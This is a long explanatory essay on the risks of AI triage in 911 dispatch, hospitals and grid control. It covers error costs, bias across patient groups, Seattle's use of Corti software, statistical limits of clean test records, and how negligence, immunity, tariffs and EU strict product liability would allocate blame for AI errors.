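Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but under-triage usually costs more than over-triage. Let *M* be the harm from missing an emergency and *N* the harm from a needless ambulance journey. If *p* is the chance that a call is an emergency, sending an ambulance does less expected harm than not sending one when:

*p > N ÷ (M + N)*

If missing an emergency is 50 times as harmful as sending an ambulance needlessly, the centre should send one whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. It will then send many ambulances that nobody needed, and its accuracy will fall.

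Suppose two systems each handle 10,000 calls, of which 100 are emergencies. The first misses 20 emergencies and sends 80 needless ambulances, so it is right 99% of the time. The second misses two and sends 198, so it is right 98% of the time. If a miss is as harmful as 50 needless journeys, the first system does 1,080 units of harm and the second does 298. The ranking can reverse when crews are scarce. If a miss is then only five times as harmful as a needless journey, the totals are 180 and 208, and the first system is slightly better. A centre that uses the same threshold for sending ambulances in all conditions will sometimes use the wrong one.

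Averages also hide differences between groups of patients. If software misses 2% of emergencies among 95% of callers and 12% among the rest, whose accents it handles badly, its overall miss rate is 2.5%, even though it is six times as likely to miss an emergency in the second group. Medical conditions can also make software less accurate for some patients. A stroke may slur a caller's speech and so introduce errors into the transcript that the software needs to detect the stroke. Older patients on beta blockers can bleed heavily without the fast pulse that a triage model may look for. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen levels in patients with dark skin, and any model that relies on the reading inherits the error.

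Small tests can't rule out such differences. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on under-triage, but their estimate was compatible with anything from half the odds for Black patients to more than seven times the odds. On borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when someone played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Another failure seems hard for a tester to predict. In a case of a suicidal patient who had identified a method, the tool displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions, but in none after the researchers added laboratory results and vital signs.

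### Seattle's 911 calls

Seattle used AI on live medical calls without publishing any measure of its errors. In 2019 the fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti, a Danish company whose software learns from recorded emergency calls. That year a city technology officer warned that the experiment posed equity risks, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The officer's memo warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race, the trade site EMS1 reports. It recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but almost none were put in place.

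Beekman (2026) reported in June, in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, that since December 2023 AI software has listened to every 911 medical call in the city and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas. The department says it first used the software only to check the quality of completed calls. American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic or order an ambulance, but the city's response-time standards don't apply to ambulances they order.

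In 2022 Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the nurse line, and was later found dead at home. The live prompts didn't exist then, but her case shows what can happen when a caller is wrongly transferred.

Because the software only suggests transfers to the nurse line, a dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt always under-triages the caller, which is the more dangerous kind of error. In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in transfers. The department later corrected the figure to 32%. Both figures measure how often callers were transferred, not how many of them should have been. Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but said in 2025 that this hadn't happened. He still considered the system validated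 and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

The department did not tell 911 callers about the AI, and the city did not review it under its surveillance ordinance. In May 2026 officials had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off. They defended the programme as a conservative use of AI. Assistant chief Chris Lombard said that dispatchers keep the final authority and are not penalised for ignoring a prompt, and that the department would be open about its AI from then on. Corti said its software supports dispatchers' judgment and doesn't override it.

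The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, repeated the point about dispatchers at a council hearing in September. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that officials also said the University of Washington was now evaluating the programme. After the 2019 memo came to light in November, experts called on the city to suspend the AI until it had completed a public evaluation.

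The department's defence assumes that dispatchers catch bad prompts, but the department has published no evidence on how often they do. The city also doesn't track how long nurse-line patients wait for an ambulance, so it has little chance of noticing when a transfer goes wrong. A useful evaluation would follow transferred callers for a day or two and count those who needed emergency treatment. It would report the results separately for calls with and without a prompt, and for callers with different accents.

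### How many clean cases are enough

A system that has never made a harmful error may be safe, or it may not have handled enough cases. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so −*np* is about −3. That gives the "rule of three":

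*95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

This is why the earlier figure for showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 was about 30,000 cases without a failure. One failure raises the number of cases needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

Most tests of difficult cases are much smaller. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 cases, some with deliberately misleading clues. Such cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but even a model that got all 50 right could have a true error rate of nearly 6% on similar cases.

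Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. If 2% of the 39,375 patients in the Greek study had been critically ill, there would have been only about 790 chances to miss such a patient. A perfect record would then show that the miss rate was below about 1 in 260, whereas counting every patient would wrongly suggest a rate below 1 in 10,000. In the earlier illustration from Salt Lake County, 600 non-emergency calls a year turned out to involve an emergency. At that rate, the county would need 50 years to collect 30,000 such calls.

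Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that software has to be better than the dispatcher, not nearly perfect. About 420 cardiac arrests in each group would be enough to reliably detect a gap as large as the one between software and dispatchers in Copenhagen, and a large city can collect that many. But cardiac arrest is a common emergency, and a rare one may provide too few cases to measure how well either the software or the dispatcher performs.

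### When clean cases stop counting

The rule holds only if future cases resemble past ones. Testing a triage model from April to September leaves out the winter flu season, and testing a pump controller only in wet years leaves out drought. A new street drug or the closure of a nearby hospital can change an emergency department's mix of patients within weeks.

Changing the model also weakens the evidence. If a supplier updates its software every two months, a hospital will never see one version handle 30,000 emergencies without a failure. The hospital can rerun its old cases on each update to find old mistakes that have returned, but this is less useful for finding new ones, especially if the developer has used the same cases to tune the model.

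Correlated failures are the most serious problem because they make *n* smaller than it looks. ChatGPT Health's perfect record on 128 answers about classic emergencies would put its failure rate below about 2% if the answers were independent. But they came from eight cases in 16 versions each. If the tool always treated the versions of a case alike, the test contained only eight independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 31%. (With so few cases, this figure needs the exact formula.)

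The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Suppose 100 call centres share one model and handle 10,000 emergencies a day between them. On one day in 1,000, a fault makes the model miss all of them. The long-run average is ten misses a day, the same as for dispatchers who each miss 1 in 1,000 independently. After 300 days without the fault, the centres would have three million cases without a miss, and the rule would seem to put the failure rate below one in a million. But the fault affects all of a day's cases together, so *n* is 300, and the fault could still occur as often as once every 100 days. The dispatchers' scattered errors would also be easier to cope with, since a neighbouring centre could take over from one in difficulty.

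Buying models from different companies may not solve this. In the retest of the ChatGPT Health cases, six models from three companies mostly gave the same answer on asthma without measurements, and that answer was wrong according to the official key. If the key was right, a second model would usually have confirmed the first one's mistake.

### Evidence for wider authority

An agency that wanted to let software act alone on some type of call could justify it with four kinds of evidence:

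- a silent trial on consecutive live calls, linked to what later happened to each caller;
- miss rates counted per emergency and reported separately for different accents, ages and conditions;
- results from many centres and seasons, all on one fixed version of the software;
- deliberate tests of unusual cases, loss of data and sudden surges in demand.

The first two could show that the software beats dispatchers on common emergencies. The third would make a shared fault more likely to appear before everyone depended on the software. All three together couldn't show that the failure rate is very low for events that happen once in ten years. For those events, an agency would have to contain the damage with hard permission limits and independent safety systems, however well the software scored on average.

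Little of this evidence is public. Brodeur and colleagues said prospective trials in real patient care are urgently needed. Utah collects monthly figures on how often doctors agree with its prescribing software, but these figures don't measure health outcomes. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to report serious incidents once its duties for high-risk systems begin. Those reports will provide a count of known failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of cases handled. They will also omit deaths that nobody connects with the software.

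The North American power grid has a better model for reporting failures. Owners of protective relays tell the reliability regulator each time a relay operates wrongly, and also how many times their relays operated in total. Engineers can therefore calculate a failure rate, compare companies, and look for a common cause when one type of relay fails in several places. Emergency centres could likewise report the number of AI triage errors and the total number of AI triage decisions for each software version.

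## Liability for carelessness among clinicians, dispatch agencies and utilities

Hard limits, human approval and testing will all miss some errors, and most people injured by them would have to sue for negligence. Supporters of relying on negligence law point out that it is already in force and covers every kind of equipment, so it doesn't depend on a legislature's definition of AI. It can also adapt, because courts compare a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable doctor, dispatcher or engineer would have done at the time, and that standard rises as professional practice improves. A hospital without triage software is unlikely to look careless in 2026 but might by 2036.

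The prospect of paying damages also gives organisations a reason to test and monitor the tools they use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, makes this argument and adds that immunity removes the incentive to take care and leaves injured people with losses they did not cause. Negligence law does not impose liability on anyone who took reasonable care, which matters to a short-staffed 911 centre whose software helps most callers.

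### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused damage of a kind the law compensates. AI can make each of these harder to prove.

A hospital plainly owes its patients a duty of care. It is less clear whether a software company owes one to a patient it has never dealt with, and American courts have often held that 911 agencies and utilities owe no such duty to individual members of the public.

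To prove a breach, the claimant has to find a careless person or organisation, since software can't be careless in the legal sense. The culprit might be a manager who bought triage software tested on adults and let nurses use it on children. Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the cost of preventing it and the usefulness of the activity. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the core of this as a formula, under which it is careless to omit a precaution when:

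*B < P × L*

The Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). If an independent check on a dispatch system costs $200,000 a year and removes a 1-in-20 annual chance of a $10 million loss, it prevents an expected loss of $500,000 a year, so the centre should pay for it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that English courts weigh the same factors without the formula, and that the calculation can't be completed when nobody can estimate the risk. The risk from edge cases usually can't be estimated, because tests contain too few of them.

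A defendant may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, but courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and it is well known that triage software can mistake a sick patient for a well one. A better defence is that the risk was known but small enough to accept. Berz compares this defence to *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. The House of Lords decided that the club had not been negligent because balls so rarely went that far.

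Proving causation means showing that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose a centre carelessly replaces its dispatchers with software that wrongly refuses an ambulance to 30 of every 10,000 callers who need one, and the dispatchers would have refused 20 of the same 30. The software has deprived ten people of an ambulance. But each of the 30 can show only a one-in-three chance of being among the ten, so on these figures alone all 30 would lose. When the dispatchers' errors overlap with the software's in this way, the general formula is:

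*chance that the software made the difference = (software's error rate − dispatchers' error rate) ÷ software's error rate*

The probability that the software caused the error exceeds one half only if the software more than doubles the error rate. Berz reports that English judges are reluctant to find causation from statistics. A recording of the call would be much better evidence if it showed that any dispatcher would have recognised the emergency.

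Even a proven delay may not count as damage. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a patient's cancer treatment and cut the chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded nothing for the lost chance, because the patient would probably not have been cured anyway. Many American states compensate patients for a lost chance. Under the English rule, software could reduce the chances of every patient in a queue who was already unlikely to recover, and none of them would be entitled to compensation for the lost chance.

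### Doctors who follow or ignore the machine

Under *Bolam* (1957), an English doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis, so a judge can find a common practice careless. Mello and Guha write in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) that American malpractice cases generally depend on what other specialists would have done.

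Berz argues that a doctor who rejects an AI's advice is not negligent merely because the AI is more accurate on average. The AI may beat the average doctor but not this one, or may do badly on patients like this one. In Berz's view, a duty to follow the advice can arise only if:

- regulators have approved the device and it suits the patient;
- a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it;
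- the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

Even then, the doctor may depart from the advice, but should be ready to give a reason based on the patient or on a known weakness of the tool, not just general unease.

A doctor can also be negligent for following an AI tool's advice. Using an endorsed tool gives the doctor a good starting defence, but Berz expects a court to examine the decision more closely if the doctor used the tool outside its intended scope, knew that it gave inconsistent answers, or ignored other evidence that contradicted it. If a patient's life is at stake and the tool gives no discernible reason for its advice, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further.

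Berz's framework is meant to move part of the burden of justification from individual doctors to the people who design, approve and endorse AI systems. This is fairer than expecting a nurse to judge a model's training data during a night shift. But the framework mostly concerns who has to explain the tool, and would not by itself make a developer or NICE pay. Berz accepts that some harms may be impossible to trace to anyone's fault, and suggests that legislators consider no-fault compensation for them.

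The framework also fits a clinic better than an emergency department. A triage nurse rarely has time to study an explanation or write down why it was unconvincing, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that explanations may not help much anyway. The framework covers analytical tools, such as software that reads scans, but not generative AI.

Legal duties to keep records could help injured patients, because a court may view their evidence more favourably when the defendant lacks records it was required to keep. Berz cites an English case in which a court did this for a deaf employee whose employer had failed to take legally required noise measurements. In another case, a missing call log did not count against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. Once the AI Act's duty to keep logs applies, a court could treat a patient's evidence as favourably as the employee's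 if a hospital in the EU deleted its logs early.

### Hospitals and the tools they choose

A hospital can be careless before a given patient arrives if it buys an AI tool that nobody has tested on similar patients, fails to train staff to use it, or ignores signs that the tool has become less accurate. Few courts have ruled on such claims. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 American court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, including some outside healthcare.

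Some cases involved faults in software for managing care or resources. Doctors using one drug-management program believed they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't, and a court upheld the claim that the program's interface was defective. A hospital allegedly harmed patients by not updating the software on a surgical microscope. Other cases involved faults in devices or in how people set them up. For example, an infusion pump delivered a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly.

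The remaining cases, in which clinicians relied on software's advice, are the closest to AI triage. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave doctors the final decision.

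A developer can therefore use a human in the loop to protect itself from liability, even if the human is unlikely to catch the system's errors. The licence helped turn the doctors into what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". But *Sampson* is a single case under one state's law, and Mello and Guha report that other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers.

Across the 51 decisions, claimants struggled when they could show that software had made an error but not which design flaw had caused it. Courts also did not appear to distinguish AI from ordinary software, although flaws are usually much harder to identify in a learned model than in ordinary code. The review dates from early 2024, and its small sample includes only disputes that reached a written decision.

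Mello and Guha advise hospitals to monitor a tool more closely if errors are likely, staff have little time to notice them, the harm would be serious and a patient could easily win compensation. They also advise hospitals to use their bargaining power when negotiating contracts. A contract could require the developer to pay for wrong outputs and the hospital to pay for misuse. It could also set a minimum level of insurance, because a bankrupt start-up could not pay what it had promised.

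### The receptionist in Croydon

Software that never gives medical advice can still make a hospital liable. Michael Darnley went to a hospital in Croydon, south London, in May 2010 after a blow to the head. A receptionist told him the wait would be four to five hours, but a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, later collapsed, and suffered permanent brain damage. If he had collapsed at the hospital, he would have had surgery sooner and made a nearly full recovery.

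Two lower courts rejected the claim, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed it in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018). It held that the hospital trust had a duty to take reasonable care not to give patients misleading information that could foreseeably lead to injury. The duty applied even though the receptionist had no medical training. The court measured the receptionist against an averagely competent and well-informed person doing that job, and accepted that the pressures on emergency departments will often affect whether a mistake counts as negligent.

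If the trust had put a chatbot or a screen at the front desk, it should owe the same duty, because it would still have chosen who or what gave patients their first information. Breach would be harder to prove, because software is not an employee. An employer in England is normally liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer was not careless, but a trust using a chatbot could argue that it had chosen and tested the software carefully and that nobody had been negligent. Unless courts judge the chatbot's answers by the standard of a competent receptionist, a patient could lose a right to compensation because the hospital used software instead of a person.

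A Canadian tribunal rejected a bolder version of that defence from Air Canada, which argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The decision doesn't bind courts in England or the United States, but its reasoning would apply equally to a hospital whose chatbot misstated waiting times.

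### Ambulances and emergency calls

In *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £362,377 against the London Ambulance Service for a delayed ambulance. On 16 February 1991, a doctor had called for an ambulance to take a patient with severe asthma to hospital "immediately". The ambulance took 34 minutes to travel 6.5 miles, and a crew member falsified the arrival time. The patient stopped breathing, which would probably not have happened if the ambulance had come 14 minutes sooner. The doctor said she would probably have asked the patient's husband to drive if she had been warned of a 40-minute wait.

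The court held that the ambulance service owed the patient a duty of care once it had accepted the call. Police and fire services mainly protect the public at large, but an ambulance service is part of the health service and was responding to a call for one named person. Once it had decided to send an ambulance, the service needed an explanation for the delay. If dispatch software had moved the call down the queue without alerting staff, that would explain the delay only if someone could show why the lower priority was reasonable.

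*Kent* would be less useful to a patient whom software had ranked below another, and most of the hard decisions in AI dispatch involve competing patients. The Court of Appeal stressed that an ambulance had been available and nobody else had needed it. It warned that different considerations might apply to disputes about resources, and thought a crew most unlikely to be negligent if, through an error of judgment, it took the less seriously injured of two patients first.

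American claimants face higher barriers. Courts in many states hold that emergency services owe their duty to the general public, so an individual who sues must show a special relationship, usually by proving that the service promised help and the caller relied on it. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman reported a burglar. The call-taker told her help would come "right away" but had recorded the wrong address, and the intruder killed her. New York's highest court upheld the award to her family because she had relied on the promise.

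An AI agent that reassures callers could create the same kind of reliance. If the New Orleans crash agent mistook a second crash for one already reported, and an injured caller hung up as a result, the caller could argue that the agent's message had stopped them from seeking help.

Many states also have statutes that protect 911 services from negligence claims, except in cases of gross negligence or something worse, such as wilful misconduct. Michigan defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it shows a "substantial lack of concern" about whether anyone gets hurt. Under that definition, a centre would be protected if it tested its software sensibly and then missed an unusual emergency, but it might lose that protection if it knew the software often misinterpreted callers with strong accents and left it running for months.

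Such laws exist for good reasons. A 911 centre can't refuse difficult callers or charge them more, and any damages may come out of its ambulance budget. Dispatchers who fear lawsuits could also send a crew to every call, leaving none for the next emergency.

### Power cuts and the contracts behind them

Electricity companies in the United States supply power under tariffs, which are regulator-approved public documents that set prices and conditions. Many tariffs also limit what the company must pay when the power fails. One tariff from Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, excused interruptions caused by the "ordinary negligence" of the company's staff, according to vLex's *Lee v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York*. The usual justification, according to Nolo's *Can I Sue for a Utility Outage?*, is that customers would otherwise pay for the lawsuits through higher bills.

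States differ on which claims these clauses can limit. Pennsylvania's regulator told utilities that a tariff could limit liability for interruptions and property damage but not for personal injury or reckless conduct, according to *Pa. Sets Policy on Liability Waivers* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1997). Texas protects utilities more, and its Supreme Court held in 2022 that a tariff can even bar claims by a customer's houseguests.

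People who have no contract with a utility may have no claim against it. On 13 July 1977 Con Edison's network failed, and most of New York City lost power for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, 77, had no running water because his building's pump was electric. On the second day he went to the basement to fetch some and fell on the dark stairs. He was a Con Edison customer for his flat, but his landlord held the contract for electricity on the stairs.

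In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that Con Edison owed no duty to a tenant who fell on his building's dark stairs during the 1977 blackout. The court accepted that his injury might have been foreseeable, but wanted to keep liability for a citywide blackout within manageable limits. It ruled this way even though a jury in an earlier case had found Con Edison grossly negligent, partly because an employee had not followed instructions to shed load after lightning struck the system. The decision therefore protected the company because its failure had hurt so many people, which is a troubling precedent if one AI controller can black out a city.

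Courts protect utilities less when electricity itself injures someone. In *Pub. Serv. Co. of Colo. v. Cuevas* (2026), a man hanging Christmas lights in a tree that had touched a power line fell and was left paraplegic. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the state regulator had no authority to approve a tariff limiting the company's liability toward people who weren't its customers. It cited an Indiana decision that let people injured at a junction with dead traffic signals sue the power company despite a similar clause. A utility may therefore face a greater risk of liability if its AI agent wrongly restores power to a fallen line than if the agent wrongly cuts power to a district.

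### What gross negligence requires

The most detailed recent ruling on load shedding comes from Texas. During a winter storm in February 2021, the state's grid operator ordered utilities to cut power. Residents alleged that the utilities had promised rotating cuts but left some homes without heat for days, had kept poor lists of critical customers, and had cut power to gas facilities that fuelled power stations. Several people died. An appeals court dismissed the ordinary negligence claims because Texas law imposes no duty of ordinary care over emergency power cuts, The Texas Lawbook reported.

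That left gross negligence. In June 2025 the Supreme Court of Texas explained in *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC* that gross negligence requires an extreme risk and a defendant who actually knew of it and went ahead with conscious indifference. The court ruled that the residents' allegations were serious but did not show indifference, but it let the residents rewrite them. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm that defended one of the power generation companies, reports that in March the court left in place a ruling that had dismissed billions of dollars in claims against those companies.

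An AI error in an edge case could hardly meet this test. The software's "knowledge" would presumably not count, and managers who did not know of the danger could not have been consciously indifferent to it. The test may also discourage monitoring, because a utility that measures its software's errors but responds slowly creates evidence against itself. It could more easily deny that it knew of the errors if it had never measured them.

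Official guidance could partly correct this. The Texas court said that a defendant who followed applicable guidelines, even nonbinding ones, will generally be presumed not to have been indifferent. A utility that followed the official advice to keep language models out of safety decisions could try to rely on that presumption, while one that ignored the advice would find it harder to claim it had not been warned.

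The court also distinguished the first power cuts from the planning before them and the decisions in the days after. It saw no sign of indifference in the first cuts, because the utilities had to act at once. This distinction matters for AI because immunity is easiest to justify for a dispatcher or engineer with seconds to decide, whereas managers choose, test and limit an AI system over months, with time to ask for advice.

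### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature passed the bill, AB 316, in September 2025 by 78 votes to none in the Assembly and 38 to none in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

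The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, compares the barred defence of blaming the AI to a negligent dog owner's blaming the dog. An AI has no bank account or insurance, so a victim who could hold only the AI liable would get nothing. The institute also expected the law to prevent years of litigation over an unsettled question.

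The change is narrow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the banned defence successfully. Business groups had feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved, but they dropped their opposition after the Senate amended it. The final text lets defendants contest causation and foreseeability, argue that someone else was partly at fault, and raise any other defence. A hospital can't defend itself by saying that its triage software acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted the error or that the developer deserves most of the blame. If the error arose in a very unusual case, arguing that nobody could have predicted it may protect the hospital almost as well as the banned defence would have.

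"Any other defence" also seems to include immunity. A separate California statute protects public agencies from claims over emergency rescue work unless their staff acted in bad faith or with gross negligence, and AB 316 does not repeal it. But legislators wrote that protection for people's actions, so a claimant could argue that it does not cover a decision that software made alone.

### Weak claims against the largest deployers

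The table shows roughly what an injured person has to prove about the organisation that used the AI. Details vary between states.

| Deployer | Fault required | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital in England or the United States | Ordinary carelessness | Showing who was careless and that it changed the outcome |
| English ambulance service that accepted a call | Ordinary carelessness | Disputes about priorities and resources |
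| 911 centre in many US states | Gross negligence or worse | Immunity, and often the need for a special relationship |
| US utility, sued by a customer over a power cut | Often gross negligence | The tariff |
| New York utility, sued by a non-customer over a citywide blackout | More than gross negligence, if a claim is possible at all | No duty of care |

A faulty diagnostic tool usually harms patients one at a time, whereas a fault in dispatch or grid software could affect a whole region in an hour. Yet people harmed in a hospital usually have to prove the least to win a claim, and people harmed by a blackout usually have to prove the most.

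Protection of this kind can reduce what a deployer is willing to spend on precautions. The $200,000 check in the earlier example prevents an expected loss of $500,000 a year. If nine in ten cases fall short of gross negligence, the centre itself can expect to pay only $50,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving the check out. Officials who fear an inquiry or bad press may pay for the check anyway, but if they don't, those pressures won't compensate the family of a caller who died.

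The family's remaining option is usually to sue the company that supplied the software, but it may be protected too. Texas's 911 statute extends its immunity to developers of software used in the service, unless they were grossly negligent, reckless or worse. Elsewhere, a developer can argue that its contract left the final decision to the dispatcher. A claim that the product was defective may avoid some of these obstacles because it does not always require proof that anyone was careless.

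## Liability without fault for makers and operators

If a triage program wrongly sends a patient home, strict liability lets the patient claim compensation from its maker without showing that anyone at the company was careless. From 9 December 2026, EU law is due to apply this kind of liability explicitly to software, including AI. Supporters think it is the fairest rule for machines whose mistakes are hard to explain. Opponents fear it will drive makers out of emergency work.

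### Why the maker might pay

To prove that a company trained its model carelessly, a claimant has to know what data the engineers used, which tests they ran and what they noticed, but the company holds that information. Even an expert with full access may be unable to explain why the model gave one patient a low score. A maker can therefore be safer from negligence claims if its product is harder to understand.

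Justice Roger Traynor of California gave the classic argument for strict liability in 1944, after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate hazards better than a customer can, and can insure against them and spread the cost among all its buyers. Suppose dispatch software handles 10 million calls a year and injures 20 callers, whose losses average $1.5 million. Few families could bear a loss that large, but the $30 million total comes to $3 a call, which most agencies could pay.

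Strict liability also affects whether a company sells a product at all. Suppose an AI system brings its maker and customers $6 million a year in benefits but does $10 million of harm to other people, even after every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law the maker owes nothing and keeps selling, but under strict liability it owes $10 million and has to redesign or withdraw the system.

### Why makers might leave the market

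Liability without fault can discourage safer software when most of the benefit goes to people other than the maker and its customers. Suppose dispatchers miss 100 of every 10,000 emergencies and software misses 60. The software's maker could face 60 claims, or $60 million at $1 million a claim, even though the software misses 40 fewer emergencies. A 911 centre that kept its dispatchers might face almost no claims, because many states give such centres immunity. The maker could raise its prices to cover the claims, but a centre that couldn't afford the software would go back to using dispatchers and missing 100 emergencies.

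Some evidence suggests that suppliers leave markets where they risk being sued. In the early 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued companies that had sold the raw materials, and several large suppliers stopped serving implant makers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in implants then fell sharply, while innovation in the materials did not. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model may earn so little from ambulance services that it would rather ban them from using the model than risk a lawsuit.

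Makers also object to paying for misuse, such as a hospital using a model on children when the maker tested it only on adults. If the maker pays, the hospital has less reason to be careful. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that small aircraft had fewer accidents after Congress ended manufacturers' liability for older planes in 1994, which suggests that owners and pilots became more careful. Ending makers' liability for software would do less to make hospitals careful unless patients could easily sue them, because a hospital that misuses software risks its patients' lives, whereas pilots risk their own.

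### When software is a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new rules treat software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI provider as its manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's system under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, which ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses for sellers of AI agents. If a dispatch company builds its product on another developer's language model and the model is defective, an injured caller can claim against both companies. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the caller can also claim against the importer.

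A hospital that only uses software it has bought is not a manufacturer, so a patient who sues the hospital must still prove negligence. But the hospital could become a manufacturer by building its own tool, since the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It could also become one by retraining a bought model on its own records, if the retraining increased the risk and changed the model's performance in a way the maker had not foreseen.

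A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One mistake doesn't prove a defect, because nobody can expect triage software to catch every emergency. Courts will have to choose a standard to compare the software with, which might be a competent nurse, rival software or the accuracy the maker advertised. An older product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

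Several of the directive's criteria favour patients. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, courts must consider its failure to do so. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. An instruction on the label to check every score would therefore protect a maker less than the licence protected the developer in the American *Sampson* case. If the software is defective and a nurse carelessly approves its score, the maker still owes the patient full compensation.

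A court may also treat a product as defective because others from the same production series were defective. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in 2015. Copies of one software version are identical, so a fault proved in one call centre could support claims against the maker from callers to any other centre using that version.

Makers of triage software seem to have a weak argument that a wrong urgency score is information rather than a product, because the directive names AI systems and recognises that software can cause damage when it runs. They might cite a 2021 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous advice about using horseradish on the skin did not make a newspaper defective.

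### Updates and continued learning

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. Under the directive, they lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a known security hole open may be liable for the resulting harm. It would not be liable for harm caused by a hospital's failure to install an update that the manufacturer had supplied.

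The European Parliament and Council also stated that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". If a system keeps learning and changes so much that the law treats it as a new product, the ten-year period after which claims expire restarts.

### What the injured person still has to prove

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. The directive also provides five presumptions, all of which the maker may rebut:

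| What has happened, or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker does not disclose the evidence it was told to | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
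| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

To use the last presumption, a claimant does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes proof difficult. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which would make the presumption easier to use. The two countries may not be allowed to do this, because member states generally can't make the directive's rules stricter or looser.

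The presumption about broken safety rules will be less useful at first, because the AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. After that, a court could presume that a triage system without the required logging was defective. Logs may be hard to get, because the disclosure rules apply between the claimant and the defendant, and a dispatch centre may hold logs that the maker does not. A caller who sues only the maker would have to rely on national law to get them from the centre.

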